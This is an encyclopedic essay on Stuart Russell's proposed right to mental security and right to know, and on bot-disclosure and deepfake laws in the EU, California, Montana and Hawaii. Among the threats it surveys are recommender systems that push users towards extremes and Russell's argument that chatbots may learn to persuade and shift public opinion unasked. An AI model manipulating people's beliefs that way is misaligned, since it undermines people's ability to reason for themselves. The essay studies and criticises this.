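# Stuart Russell's proposed right to mental security

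## What Russell proposed, in the book and since

The right to mental security is a proposed human right "to live in a largely true information environment". The information environment is everything a person reads, sees and hears and uses to form beliefs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the right in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on how people might keep control of artificial intelligence. Since 2022 he has pressed for a narrower right, to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine.

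Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Since about 2013, most of his research has been on how people could keep control of machines more capable than they are. Mental security is a side topic for him. He discusses it in a little over three pages (107 to 110) of a chapter on the misuse of AI, where he suggests the right but does not draft any text for it.

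### The argument from physical security

Russell starts from physical security. On page 107 of *Human Compatible*, he writes that it has gradually improved to the point where most people go about their day without constant fear of injury or death. Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in 1948, recognises a right to "security of person". Russell wants the same for the mind. The analogy suggests how strict the right would be. People have security of person when violence is rare enough, and the law firm enough against it, that they can plan their lives without expecting it, even though some people still get hurt. Similarly, the word "largely" in Russell's definition seems to describe the general condition of what reaches a person, so a single lie would not breach the right.

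Russell argues that people need this protection because they are bad at doubting. They believe their eyes and ears, and they trust relatives, friends, teachers and some of the media to say what they believe to be true. They don't expect the truth from politicians or used-car sellers, but still find it hard to believe how brazenly these people sometimes lie. Russell appeals to common experience and cites no experiments, but his conclusion that people are "extremely vulnerable" to the technology of misinformation is an empirical claim that could be tested.

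He then looks for the right in the Declaration and does not find it. Article 18 protects freedom of thought and Article 19 freedom of opinion and expression. But thoughts and opinions come partly from the information environment, and under Article 19 everyone may also "impart information and ideas through any media and regardless of frontiers". Nothing in the article requires the information to be true. So anyone, anywhere, has a right to feed anyone else falsehoods. (Russell shortens the quotation. The full article also covers the freedom to hold opinions without interference and to seek and receive information, and a lawyer hoping to find mental security in the existing text would probably begin with those words.)

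Finally, Russell criticizes democratic governments. He says that they, and the United States above all, have been reluctant or constitutionally unable to stop people spreading falsehoods on matters of public concern, because they fear government control of speech. He accepts that this fear is justifiable, but objects that the democracies instead placed "a naïve trust" in the idea that truth wins in the end without help. The one exception he names is Germany, with its Network Enforcement Act, and he reports that critics find the Act unworkable and undemocratic. He says the democracies could have pursued the idea that there is no freedom of thought without access to true information. He gives this idea half a sentence, but it may be the most useful legal thought in the passage, since it would make mental security a condition of the freedom that Article 18 already protects.

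### The threats

Just before the proposal, on pages 104 to 106, Russell describes how surveillance lets one party control another's behaviour. The crude method is automated blackmail, in which software reads or listens until it finds something shameful, demands money, and uses the amount it extracts to learn to do better. The subtler method is to change people's beliefs by changing their information environment.

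Advertisers and propagandists have done that for centuries. Russell says AI adds knowledge of the individual and feedback. A system can track one person's reading habits, preferences and likely state of knowledge, then tailor a message to influence that person as much as possible while minimizing the risk that they disbelieve it. It can then record whether the person opened the message, how long they spent on it and which links they followed. It uses these signals to assess immediately whether the attempt worked and to improve the next one.

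In 2019 that mostly meant choosing among messages. By 2023 large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text after training on vast amounts of human writing, could also compose them. In July of that year, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that one could give such a system everything a person had ever published or posted, ask it for a disinformation campaign against that person, and "do that for a million people before lunch", according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). In a radio interview summarised in CITRIS's *Can AI can be regulated?*, he pointed out that a system can also notice a person's reservations during a conversation and adjust its tactics. In December, he wrote in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that the 2016 Russian campaign against the United States cost roughly $20 million and would now cost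 closer to $1,000, an estimate he took from Lyric Jain's evidence to a House of Lords committee.

Recommender systems, which choose what each user of a platform sees, are a different sort of threat because the people who run them need not intend any deception. Russell explains the mechanism on pages 8 and 9 of *Human Compatible*. Designers typically set the system to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what it shows. It can do this by learning what the user likes or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict.

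Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate reader clicks on the best available item three times in ten and a committed partisan six times in ten. A system that adds up clicks over months gains by turning moderates into partisans, even if the articles that shift them attract few clicks at first, while a system that counts only the next click gains nothing by it. The first system can learn this by trial and error, without any concept of politics. Russell argues that people with extreme views are more predictable, so such a system shifts readers towards the extremes. He allows that die-hard centrists may reliably click on some category of article, though he finds it hard to imagine one.

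This would be manipulation in the ordinary sense of changing what someone believes or wants by means that bypass or exploit their reasoning. In the book, Russell states as fact that it has happened, and counts "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences. His written testimony of July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), is more careful. It relies on theoretical analysis and simulations, citing a 2022 paper that he wrote with Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, and on "common sense" for polarisation. He had no direct measurement of the effect, and he adds that the platforms' secrecy has prevented the large experiments that would test the hypothesis. At the hearing he said he had negotiated for data with one large platform for three years before it pulled out, and that an OECD official had told him he was about the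 tenth person with that story.

The remaining threats concern fabrication. Deepfakes are realistic generated video, audio or images of real people doing or saying things they did not. Russell's example is phone footage of a senator taking a bribe from a cocaine dealer, which anyone could soon make from little more than a verbal description. Such footage can leave viewers with "unshakeable beliefs" about an event that never took place. A bot is an online account whose messages come mostly or wholly from software. Armies of millions of bots can post billions of comments and recommendations a day. That volume is enough to swamp people trying to exchange truthful information, even if the posts convince no one. Bots also corrupt the ratings that buyers and sellers depend on at eBay, Taobao and Amazon.

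### The remedies

That damage to ratings matters because most of Russell's remedies work by repairing reputation. People and platforms judge a source by what other trusted sources report about it, and Russell points out on page 108 of *Human Compatible* that this is circular. If enough of those reports are false, honest sources lose their standing and dishonest ones gain it. Fact-checking sites have the same problem, because anyone can open one, and some people open them to declare lies true.

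His first remedy is to bring in facts from outside the circle, since a single fact that is certainly true can discredit any number of sources that contradict it. In many countries, notaries already supply such facts for legal and property records. They usually have no stake in the transaction and are licensed by a government or professional society. In the City of London, the Worshipful Company of Scriveners has done this work since 1373, which Russell takes as a sign that truth-telling can be a stable trade. Fact-checkers could become a similar profession, with formal standards, qualifications and licences. He also mentions the W3C Credible Web group and the Credibility Coalition, which work on methods for rating information providers so that users can filter out unreliable ones.

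Another remedy is to make lying expensive. Some hotel-review sites accept reviews only from people who have booked and paid for a room at the hotel through the site, while others accept reviews from anybody. Russell reports that ratings are far less biased on the sites that require a booking, because a fraudulent review there costs the price of an unnecessary room. The scheme is attractive because no official has to decide whether a review is true.

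Russell is much warier of legal penalties ("no one wants a Ministry of Truth") and argues for only one. He argues that since many countries and US states forbid recording a telephone call without permission, it ought at least to be possible to penalise the creation of fictitious audio and video recordings of real people. This is narrower than a ban on falsehood, because a court would have to decide whether a recorded event took place, as courts already do, rather than settle a public controversy.

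Russell relies on incentives for the rest. Almost nobody knowingly wants to hear lies, so people of every political persuasion have a reason to adopt tools that help them tell truth from falsehood. Nobody wants a reputation as a liar, least of all news outlets, so publishers have a reason to sign codes of conduct. Platforms could then let users choose to see only sources that have signed and that submit to outside fact-checking.

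These remedies do not cover all the threats he lists. They all target false statements or fabricated recordings, but a recommender system can push a reader towards an extreme using only accurate articles, and a tailored message can mislead by what it leaves out. Someone could live in a largely true information environment and still be the victim of both. On page 252, Russell predicts a prohibition on designs that "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior", but he does not connect it with mental security. Anyone writing the right into law would have to decide whether to include that prohibition.

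### Machines that pass as people

The book also discusses machines that pass themselves off as human, separately, in a discussion of work on pages 124 to 126. Russell argues that if being human is the main thing people will have left to sell to one another, then making imitation humans is a bad idea, especially because appearances fool people so easily. Alan Turing hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines the shape of the human body, but several research groups have done so. Russell grants that their robots may be useful for studying how people respond to machines. As prototypes of commercial products, he calls them "a form of dishonesty" because they bypass conscious awareness and appeal directly to the emotions. He suggests that it would be easier to switch off and recycle a malfunctioning grey box, even one that squawked in protest, than a lifelike android such as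 JiaJia or Geminoid DK. He also worries about small children in the care of machines that look like parents and appear to love them.

A right to know would not resolve this complaint, because an adult who knows that Geminoid DK is a robot may still hesitate to switch it off. Russell therefore proposes changing how robots look. He sees no good reason for them to be humanoid and suggests something like a centaur, with four legs and two arms. Software raises the same problem. In his 2023 testimony, Russell wrote that millions of people had come to rely on language models as their main emotional contact. Presumably most of them knew they were talking to software.

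Russell notes in one sentence on page 251 of the book that California has a new law forbidding AI systems to impersonate humans in certain circumstances. He thinks the law has some bearing on the safety and control of AI, but he does not mention mental security there.

### From mental security to a right to know

Russell also does not use the phrase "right to mental security" in his later magazine article of October 2022, his CNN interview of May 2023, his written and spoken testimony of July 2023, or his statement to a Senate forum that December. In the article and the July testimony, he asks for a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. He does not use that phrase in the interview or the December statement.

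The magazine article appeared in *The House*, which covers the British Parliament, the week before Russell lectured there on 18 October 2022. PoliticsHome published the text as *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences*. Most of the article is about other topics. Russell complains that governments and companies have produced more than 300 sets of AI principles, most of them platitudes. He makes an exception for the European Union's draft AI Act, which he says bans the impersonation of human beings by AI and so creates an "entirely necessary right to know". Russell treats the ban and the right as one thing, but in practice they could require different things. A ban on impersonation binds whoever runs the machine, whether or not anyone asks, while a right to know might require no more than a notice in small print or an honest answer to a direct question.

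In the CNN interview, Russell again cited California's law, which he said stops AI systems from impersonating humans to win votes for a candidate. He called American regulation a patchwork and said a state-by-state approach would be inadequate.

Russell made the demand most strongly on 25 July 2023, before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his opening statement, *AI Regulation*, he proposed four measures, the first of which was "an absolute right to know" whether the other party is human or a machine. The others were a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and the removal from the market of systems that break the rules. In his written testimony, he called the right "particularly important" and suggested that better digital proof of identity may also be necessary to make it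 harder for machines to pose as particular individuals. He did not list exceptions to the right in either text or say who would be obliged to honour it.

Russell told the senators why the right would be hard to honour. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he said it is very difficult to tell that a machine wrote a short text if the sender wants to hide it. He recommended a scheme from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. An encrypted store would hold every output of a model, and a platform could check an uploaded text against the store without exposing private information. The scheme depends on the cooperation of everyone who runs a model. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who testified beside him, had just warned that some people using openly released models would not obey a rule on watermarks. Those people would have no more reason to keep such a store.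 Bengio preferred to restrict social media accounts to human beings who had identified themselves, ideally in person.

Russell wanted machine-generated images to carry labels that nobody could miss, such as a big red frame. His model was the American rule that makes credit card companies print in large type the interest rate and main fees, which were once hidden in 14 pages of tiny print.

Russell repeated much of his 2019 programme at this hearing without using its old name. He said that equity markets have auditors because they would collapse if companies could invent their quarterly figures, and that property has title registries and notaries, but that public information has nothing comparable. In the book he had imagined professional standards for fact-checkers emerging somehow, but now he thought that governments could help with licensing and standards. He denied that this amounted to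 a Ministry of Truth and compared it to the courts, which have standards for finding out the truth but do not dictate it. In the written version he prefers independent ratings of sources, coupled with filters on the platforms, to moderation by the platforms. He also proposed the penalty for fabricated recordings again, this time as a rule against depicting real people in fictitious events, and added an exception for good-faith satire.

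Russell also described a different right to know that afternoon. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that people in a democracy have a right to know if an algorithm is subverting it. Satisfying this right would require platforms to open their data to researchers, and labeling bots would not help. He was pessimistic about enforcement. The United States has a Do Not Call list, and he understood it to be a federal crime for a company to make automated calls to people on it. He guessed that hundreds of billions of these crimes, perhaps a trillion, take place every year with almost no enforcement. The figure is rough, but the example is a fair warning that machines can violate rights of this kind far faster than people can complain.

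Russell's statement for the Senate's AI forum of 6 December 2023 is mostly about catastrophic risk, and he refers senators back to his July proposals without repeating them. He does return to manipulation, arguing that chatbots may pick up the goal of persuading people from the human writing they imitate. With hundreds of millions of daily users, he argues, they could shift public opinion in ways that nobody chose, for instance towards hostility to China. His examples of behaviour that should take a system off the market at once include self-replication, breaking into other computers, leaking classified information and defaming real people, but not impersonating a human being.

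The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a non-profit organisation that dates from 2024 and has Russell as its president, according to doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. Russell set out its priorities for 2026 in a webinar, which is summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). The summary appears to be machine-written. If it is accurate, the association's policy priorities by January 2026 included the right to know and a set of "behavioral red lines" against impersonating humans, self-replication and giving advice on bioweapons. Developers would have to prove before release that their systems stay within these lines. The priorities also include protecting children from AI systems that make them emotionally dependent, which takes up the book's worry about lifelike carers.

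Requiring proof before release is stronger than a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, if the law enforces that duty only after someone complains. It also requires deciding how often a system may fail, a question that the word "absolute" had obscured. In Stellar Moments' account, Russell says that different harms deserve different tolerances. He suggests perhaps one chance in 100 million per year for human extinction, whereas impersonation might be acceptable once a month. The summary does not make clear whether he meant once a month for each system or for all systems combined. Even the per-system limit would be very demanding for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

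## Can the right be written as an enforceable rule?

Russell left the drafting to others, who must decide who owes the duty, what exactly the law protects, who rules on breaches, and what happens after a breach. These choices depend on one another. For example, someone must judge what is true if the law protects a right to true content, but not if it protects a right to know who is speaking.

### Who owes the duty

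Human rights treaties bind states, so a human right to mental security would first impose duties on governments. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes "security of person" legally binding. The UN committee that interprets the Covenant reads this as requiring states not to attack people and to protect them from foreseeable attacks by others. A right to mental security modelled on Article 9 would forbid governments to run bot armies against their own citizens and require them to legislate against private ones.

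This option suits Russell's definition. If a third of what someone reads in a month is false, the fault may lie with a thousand writers, none of whom did much harm alone. Only a body with some control over the whole information environment could be held responsible for whether that environment is "largely" true.

It is hard to sue over such a general duty, as the Council of Europe's work on AI illustrates. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* that the Council's expert committee started from rights already in international law and looked for obligations to match. The treaty that followed in 2024 requires states to adopt measures that seek to protect people's ability to "freely form opinions". This ability is close to mental security, but a government could meet the requirement with almost any reasonable programme.

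Platforms are a more practical target because there are few of them and they control what users see. California tried regulating them with AB 2655, a 2024 law that required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report (Washington Examiner, *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*). Anyone could file a report (Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law*, 2024). In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He permanently barred enforcement and California appealed, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represented X. The two sides were still filing briefs in March 2026.

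A drafter could avoid Section 230 by regulating the platform's own conduct, such as how its recommender system ranks posts. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression protected by the First Amendment. The Court left open whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, which is roughly the kind of system Russell worries about.

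Russell now favours duties on AI developers, which take effect before a system reaches the public. These duties do not address people who run openly released models as they please, or falsehoods that people write themselves. Fraud and defamation law instead put the duty on the speaker, who is usually best placed to know that a statement is false. But many speakers are anonymous or abroad, and the free-speech objection is strongest when the law punishes the statement itself.

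### What the law protects

The most literal draft of the rule would protect true content. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's sentence about mental security and objects that laws against lies and fraud have long struggled with subtle borderline cases. He doesn't see AI making this much easier. Hanson seems to be almost alone in criticising the proposal by name, and he gives it three sentences in a review mainly about the control of advanced AI.

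His objection is right about a general ban on falsehood. Misleading averages, exaggerated promises and out-of-date statistics are all borderline cases, and they are common in political argument. But borderline cases haven't stopped legislatures from banning fraud, because fraud also requires that the victim relied on the false statement and suffered a loss. The objection therefore supports a narrow law more than it supports having no law.

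American constitutional law leads to a similar result. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to claim military honours falsely. Xavier Alvarez had lied about holding the Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, but only four joined the main opinion. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that under the ruling a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely by being false, but that protecting lies as fully as true speech would be a further step. In 2013, Congress passed a narrower law that covers people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

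A general right to true content would almost certainly fail in the United States. Russell's argument that freedom of thought depends on true information may persuade a court elsewhere. Germany's Constitutional Court, for instance, holds that the constitutional protection of opinion does not cover factual claims that are knowingly or demonstrably false.

A drafter could protect people from manipulation instead. The European Union has done this in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, a ban in force since 2 February 2025. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out its elements, all of which a regulator must establish:

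- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This reaches both developers and users of AI, but never a person who deceives others unaided.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially. Because the effect is enough, a company can breach the ban without meaning to.
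- The distortion works by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

The last element, harm, narrows the ban most. A recital to the Act mentions important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and allows for harm that accumulates over time. A changed vote is hard to fit into any of these categories. The Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, also apply, so the ban doesn't cover a military propaganda system.

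The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are non-binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people able to choose for themselves. Under the guidelines, personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone is clearly deceptive, and a system that learns manipulative techniques in training can fall under the ban even if nobody designed those techniques.

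That last point seems to fit the recommender systems that worry Russell, but proving a breach would still be very difficult. A regulator would have to identify decisions that readers would not otherwise have made, then show that those decisions caused significant harm.

The remaining option is to protect people's knowledge of whether they are communicating with a machine, by requiring machine-written messages to be labelled. A court can decide whether software sent a message without deciding whether the message is true or how it affected the reader's mind. The duty is also compatible with anonymity, since the label "a machine wrote this" doesn't identify anyone. Its weakness is that it allows a labelled machine to lie and manipulate unless another law forbids it.

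### Who decides

Germany left the first decision about what to remove to the platforms. Under the Network Enforcement Act of 2017, social networks with at least two million registered users in the country had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful content within seven days. A company that systematically failed to do this could be fined up to €50 million. The networks also had to publish reports on the complaints they received. The Act created no offence of lying, although Russell discusses it as a measure against falsehood. It defined "unlawful" content as content that breached one of about twenty existing provisions of the criminal code, such as those on insult, defamation and incitement to hatred, so a false story that breached none of them could stay up.

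Critics objected mainly to the incentives the Act created. A platform could be fined for leaving up unlawful posts but faced no penalty under the Act for deleting lawful ones, and no court had to review a post before the platform removed it. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, raised these concerns before the Act passed, and Human Rights Watch called for its repeal in 2018. In January of that year, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* after it parodied a far-right politician.

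The platforms reported that in the first half of 2018 YouTube removed roughly a quarter of the items users complained about under the Act, Facebook about a fifth and Twitter about a tenth, so they were plainly not deleting everything on request. But the figures don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, which is what worried the critics.

Germany added a way for users to contest decisions in 2021 and repealed nearly all of its Network Enforcement Act in May 2024, after the EU's Digital Services Act replaced it. The European law has no 24-hour deadline for removing posts. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post, hear the user's complaint and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and can face fines of up to 6 per cent of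 worldwide turnover. The European Commission supervises that duty by judging how a platform runs its system, and can leave decisions about individual posts to others. This duty is probably the closest existing law to Russell's "largely true", because an occasional falsehood on a platform does not in itself breach it.

California, by contrast, let almost anyone sue under AB 2839, which it enacted alongside AB 2655. The law prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and video of candidates in the months around an election if the content was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Any recipient could sue for damages, even against someone who had only reposted the material. Mendez also struck down this law, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He wrote that it let almost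 anyone "act as a censorship czar". Defamation law avoids this danger by allowing only the person whose reputation suffered to sue.

The judge also found the test of harm too vague for anyone to apply. For example, a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might drive away some voters and attract others. The lawsuit began with a parody by Christopher Kohls that used a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered the parody.

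Officials in Montana had a similar problem. The state's 2025 law restricts AI-generated political messages in the 60 days before voting begins, with civil and criminal penalties. Its election regulator received three complaints about one committee's mailers. In August 2026, just before a federal court hearing, the regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that the complaints would be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the committee. In September, federal judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The committee was not punished, but it faced months of uncertainty in an election year.

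### What the remedy is

Hanson also objects that people often prefer to deal with lies through social mechanisms other than law. Russell largely agrees, since most of his remedies rely on reputation and voluntary standards. Such alternatives also matter under American law, because a law that restricts speech based on its content must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. A court will therefore ask whether fact-checking or public education would have worked instead.

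Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote. But the state had not shown that less restrictive methods would fail. Its expert said deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the crowd-sourced corrections on X.

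Hawaii lost the same argument on 30 January 2026, when Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a law against recklessly distributing deceptive election media. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the two experts disagreed about counter-speech but agreed that better media literacy would help. The state's expert objected mainly that improving it would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. In both cases, the state had to prove that corrections or lessons would work less well than a ban, and failed. Neither ruling establishes that they work as well. A correction may come too late if a false message is sent the night before a vote.

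Labelling requirements failed in these cases, as bans did. California let satirists publish if they added a disclaimer in text so large that it could fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the rule on text size, but he found that the law would then require labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive.

He did suggest narrower drafts. California could target false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, ban demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates who suffer harm sue. California also still had a more modest disclosure law in October 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). It requires candidates and political committees to disclose that they used AI to create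 or substantially alter an advertisement.

Russell's proposed penalty for fictitious recordings of real people would avoid some of California's mistakes. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, isn't confined to elections, and exempts good-faith satire without requiring a label. But it has no harm requirement, and *Alvarez* suggests that an American court would want one. Congress included one in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or generated, of identifiable people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

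### Rights that might do the same work

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects "physical and mental integrity", so a new right may not be necessary. But the article's detailed provisions all concern medicine and biology, and a court would first have to accept that misinformation or manipulation can injure the mind in the sense the article covers. The Charter also binds EU institutions and member states, so a user could not simply invoke it against a platform.

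Freedom of thought is more promising. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that it has four parts. People need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should foster an environment in which thought can be free. The last two come close to what Russell wants. To tell impermissible alteration from ordinary influence, Shaheed considered factors such as consent, concealment and imbalances of power. But international law allows no exceptions to freedom of thought. If every misleading advertisement breached it, no government could weigh the breach against free speech, so courts have a strong reason to reserve the right for extreme cases.

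Writers on cognitive liberty, a person's right to control their own mind, are mostly concerned with brain technology. The legal philosopher Jan Christoph Bublitz has argued for a right to mental self-determination. He and Reinhard Merkel have also argued for criminal penalties for some interventions that bypass a person's control over their own mind. They would treat direct interventions, such as drugs or brain stimulation, more strictly than influence that arrives through the senses. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They define a threat to mental integrity as one that involves direct access to neural signals without consent and causes harm, so a deepfake or a tailored message would not qualify.

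The philosopher Lani Watson comes closer to Russell's concern with truth. In *The Right to Know* (2021) she defends epistemic rights, which are rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. One of her examples is Purdue Pharma, which misled doctors and patients about how addictive its painkiller OxyContin was. The company sold the drug and the patients took it, so it is easy to say who owed the information and to whom. A stranger posting about politics has no such relationship with the reader, so Watson's approach may work better for particular relationships than for the information environment as a whole.

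### Three wordings tried on three messages

Suppose that a legislature is considering these drafts:

1. Everyone has the right not to receive false statements of fact on matters of public concern.
2. No one may influence another person's decisions by means that bypass or exploit their reasoning.
3. Everyone has the right to know whether a message comes from a person or a machine.

Here are three invented messages. In the first, a campaign uses software to identify a voter as a nurse and write her a message saying that a candidate voted to close two hospitals. The claim is true, but the message omits that the same vote opened three larger hospitals. The second is an unlabelled satirical video in which a synthetic mayor promises to tax sunlight. In the third, a man types a post saying that the polls close at six, when they close at eight.

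| Draft | True but one-sided message | Satirical deepfake | False post by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| True content | Misses it | Catches it, unless satire is exempt | Catches it |
| No manipulation | Uncertain | Probably misses it | Catches it only if he lied |
| Who is speaking | Catches only a missing label | Uncertain | Misses it |

The draft on true content works for the polling hours, which anyone can check. It doesn't cover the nurse's message, because every sentence in it is accurate. Extending the draft to misleading omissions would cover that message, but also most election leaflets. Even without that extension, the draft covers the video of the mayor, who never said those words. A drafter could exempt videos that no reasonable viewer would believe, but some people thought Kohls's parodies were real.

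Under the manipulation draft, the nurse's case depends on whether using her job to choose a fact exploits her reasoning or merely addresses her interests. Doorstep canvassers also choose facts this way. Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply, because it also requires appreciable impairment and significant harm. The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, restrict the personal data that campaigns may use for online targeting, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether a message exploits someone's reasoning. The draft covers a deliberate lie about polling hours but not an honest mistake, although either could cause a reader to miss her chance to vote. Article 5(1)(a) would cover neither, because the man used no AI system.

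The draft on who is speaking requires the campaign to tell the nurse that software wrote to her, but then permits the same message word for word. If a volunteer reads the text and presses "send", it is unclear whether the campaign must tell her even that. The video is also hard to classify, because a person wrote the joke and a machine supplied the voice. If the machine counts as the speaker, the video needs the label that Mendez rejected for parody. If the comedian does, viewers get no warning. The man with the wrong polling hours is who he appears to be, so he complies fully.

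## Laws that make bots say they are not human

The draft that requires bots to say they are not human did the least of the three to address the nurse's message, the fake mayor and the wrong polling hours. But legislatures have been more willing to pass it than the other two, partly because courts would not have to rule on what is true. The rule also favours no political side and requires only one line of text from an honest operator.

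Others proposed such laws before Russell took up the idea. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh called for a law requiring autonomous systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He also wanted designers to make these systems hard to mistake for anything else, which would have dealt with Russell's complaint about lifelike androids. The paper's title refers to a British Act of 1865 that required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared machines that pass as human to forged banknotes, which harm everyone who relies on money, including people who never handle a forgery. He wanted severe penalties both for companies that make counterfeit people and for anyone who passes them on.

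Dennett's comparison raises the question of whether the law should bind the person who uses the machine or the company that makes it, and the laws passed since then differ on this. California's first bot law binds the user, while the European Union's main rule binds the maker.

### California's bot law, clause by clause

California's governor signed the state's bot law, *Senate Bill No. 1001* (California Legislature, 2018), in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law is about a page long, and nearly every phrase in it narrows its scope.

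The statute defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An account on which a human writes every third post probably falls outside this definition. The statute also defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that it is itself the person responsible for its bot's posts. A court would probably reject that reading because it would exempt nearly all commercial bots, but a drafter should write "human being" instead of "person".

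California's law applies only if the bot's user intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, for the purpose of knowingly deceiving that person about the content of the communication. Suppose a furniture shop's bot calls itself Kate and gives a customer the correct price and firmness of a mattress. The bot has misled the customer about its identity, but it is hard to find anything misleading in the content of its message. If the bot adds that the mattress cured its own bad back, the case is much stronger. A California prosecutor therefore has to show deception about content, which a rule about identity was supposed to make unnecessary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You* (2018) predicted that these intent requirements would make violations harder to prove.

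The deception must also be meant to encourage a sale of goods or services or to influence a vote in an election. The law does not cover bots that spread rumours about a vaccine or harass a journalist unless someone can link them to one of those purposes.

Anyone who discloses that an account is a bot avoids liability under California's bot law, provided the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* points out that the law therefore does not require disclosure. A bot that deceives nobody needs no label. An operator who labels a deceptive bot is protected only under this law and can still face a claim for fraud or unfair business practices.

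The statute covers bots on small sites as well as large ones, including a forum with 300 members. It mentions online platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States, but the term appears in only one operative clause, under which the law imposes no duty on the service providers of such platforms.

California's bot disclosure law doesn't specify who enforces it or what the penalty is. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the state Attorney General, and perhaps district and city attorneys, to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs could also try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they must have lost money or property, which voters deceived by a bot usually haven't.

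No enforcement action under the bot law seems to have been reported in the seven years since it took effect. The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from a 2025 bill to strengthen the law and give it an enforcement clause. The 15-page staff analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), cites no past case, though the staff had good reason to include one. Businesses may have labelled their bots because of the law or because customers dislike being fooled, and the lack of cases doesn't show which.

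### Anonymous speakers and the First Amendment

Earlier versions of the law were stricter. According to Epiq's *California Online Bot Law*, they would have required platforms to let users report suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to act, and send details to the Attorney General. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, objected that people would report opponents they knew to be human. A platform with three days to decide would suspend some of them by mistake. A person accused of being a bot has few ways to prove otherwise without revealing their identity, which is dangerous for someone who writes under a false name to avoid an employer or a violent ex-husband.

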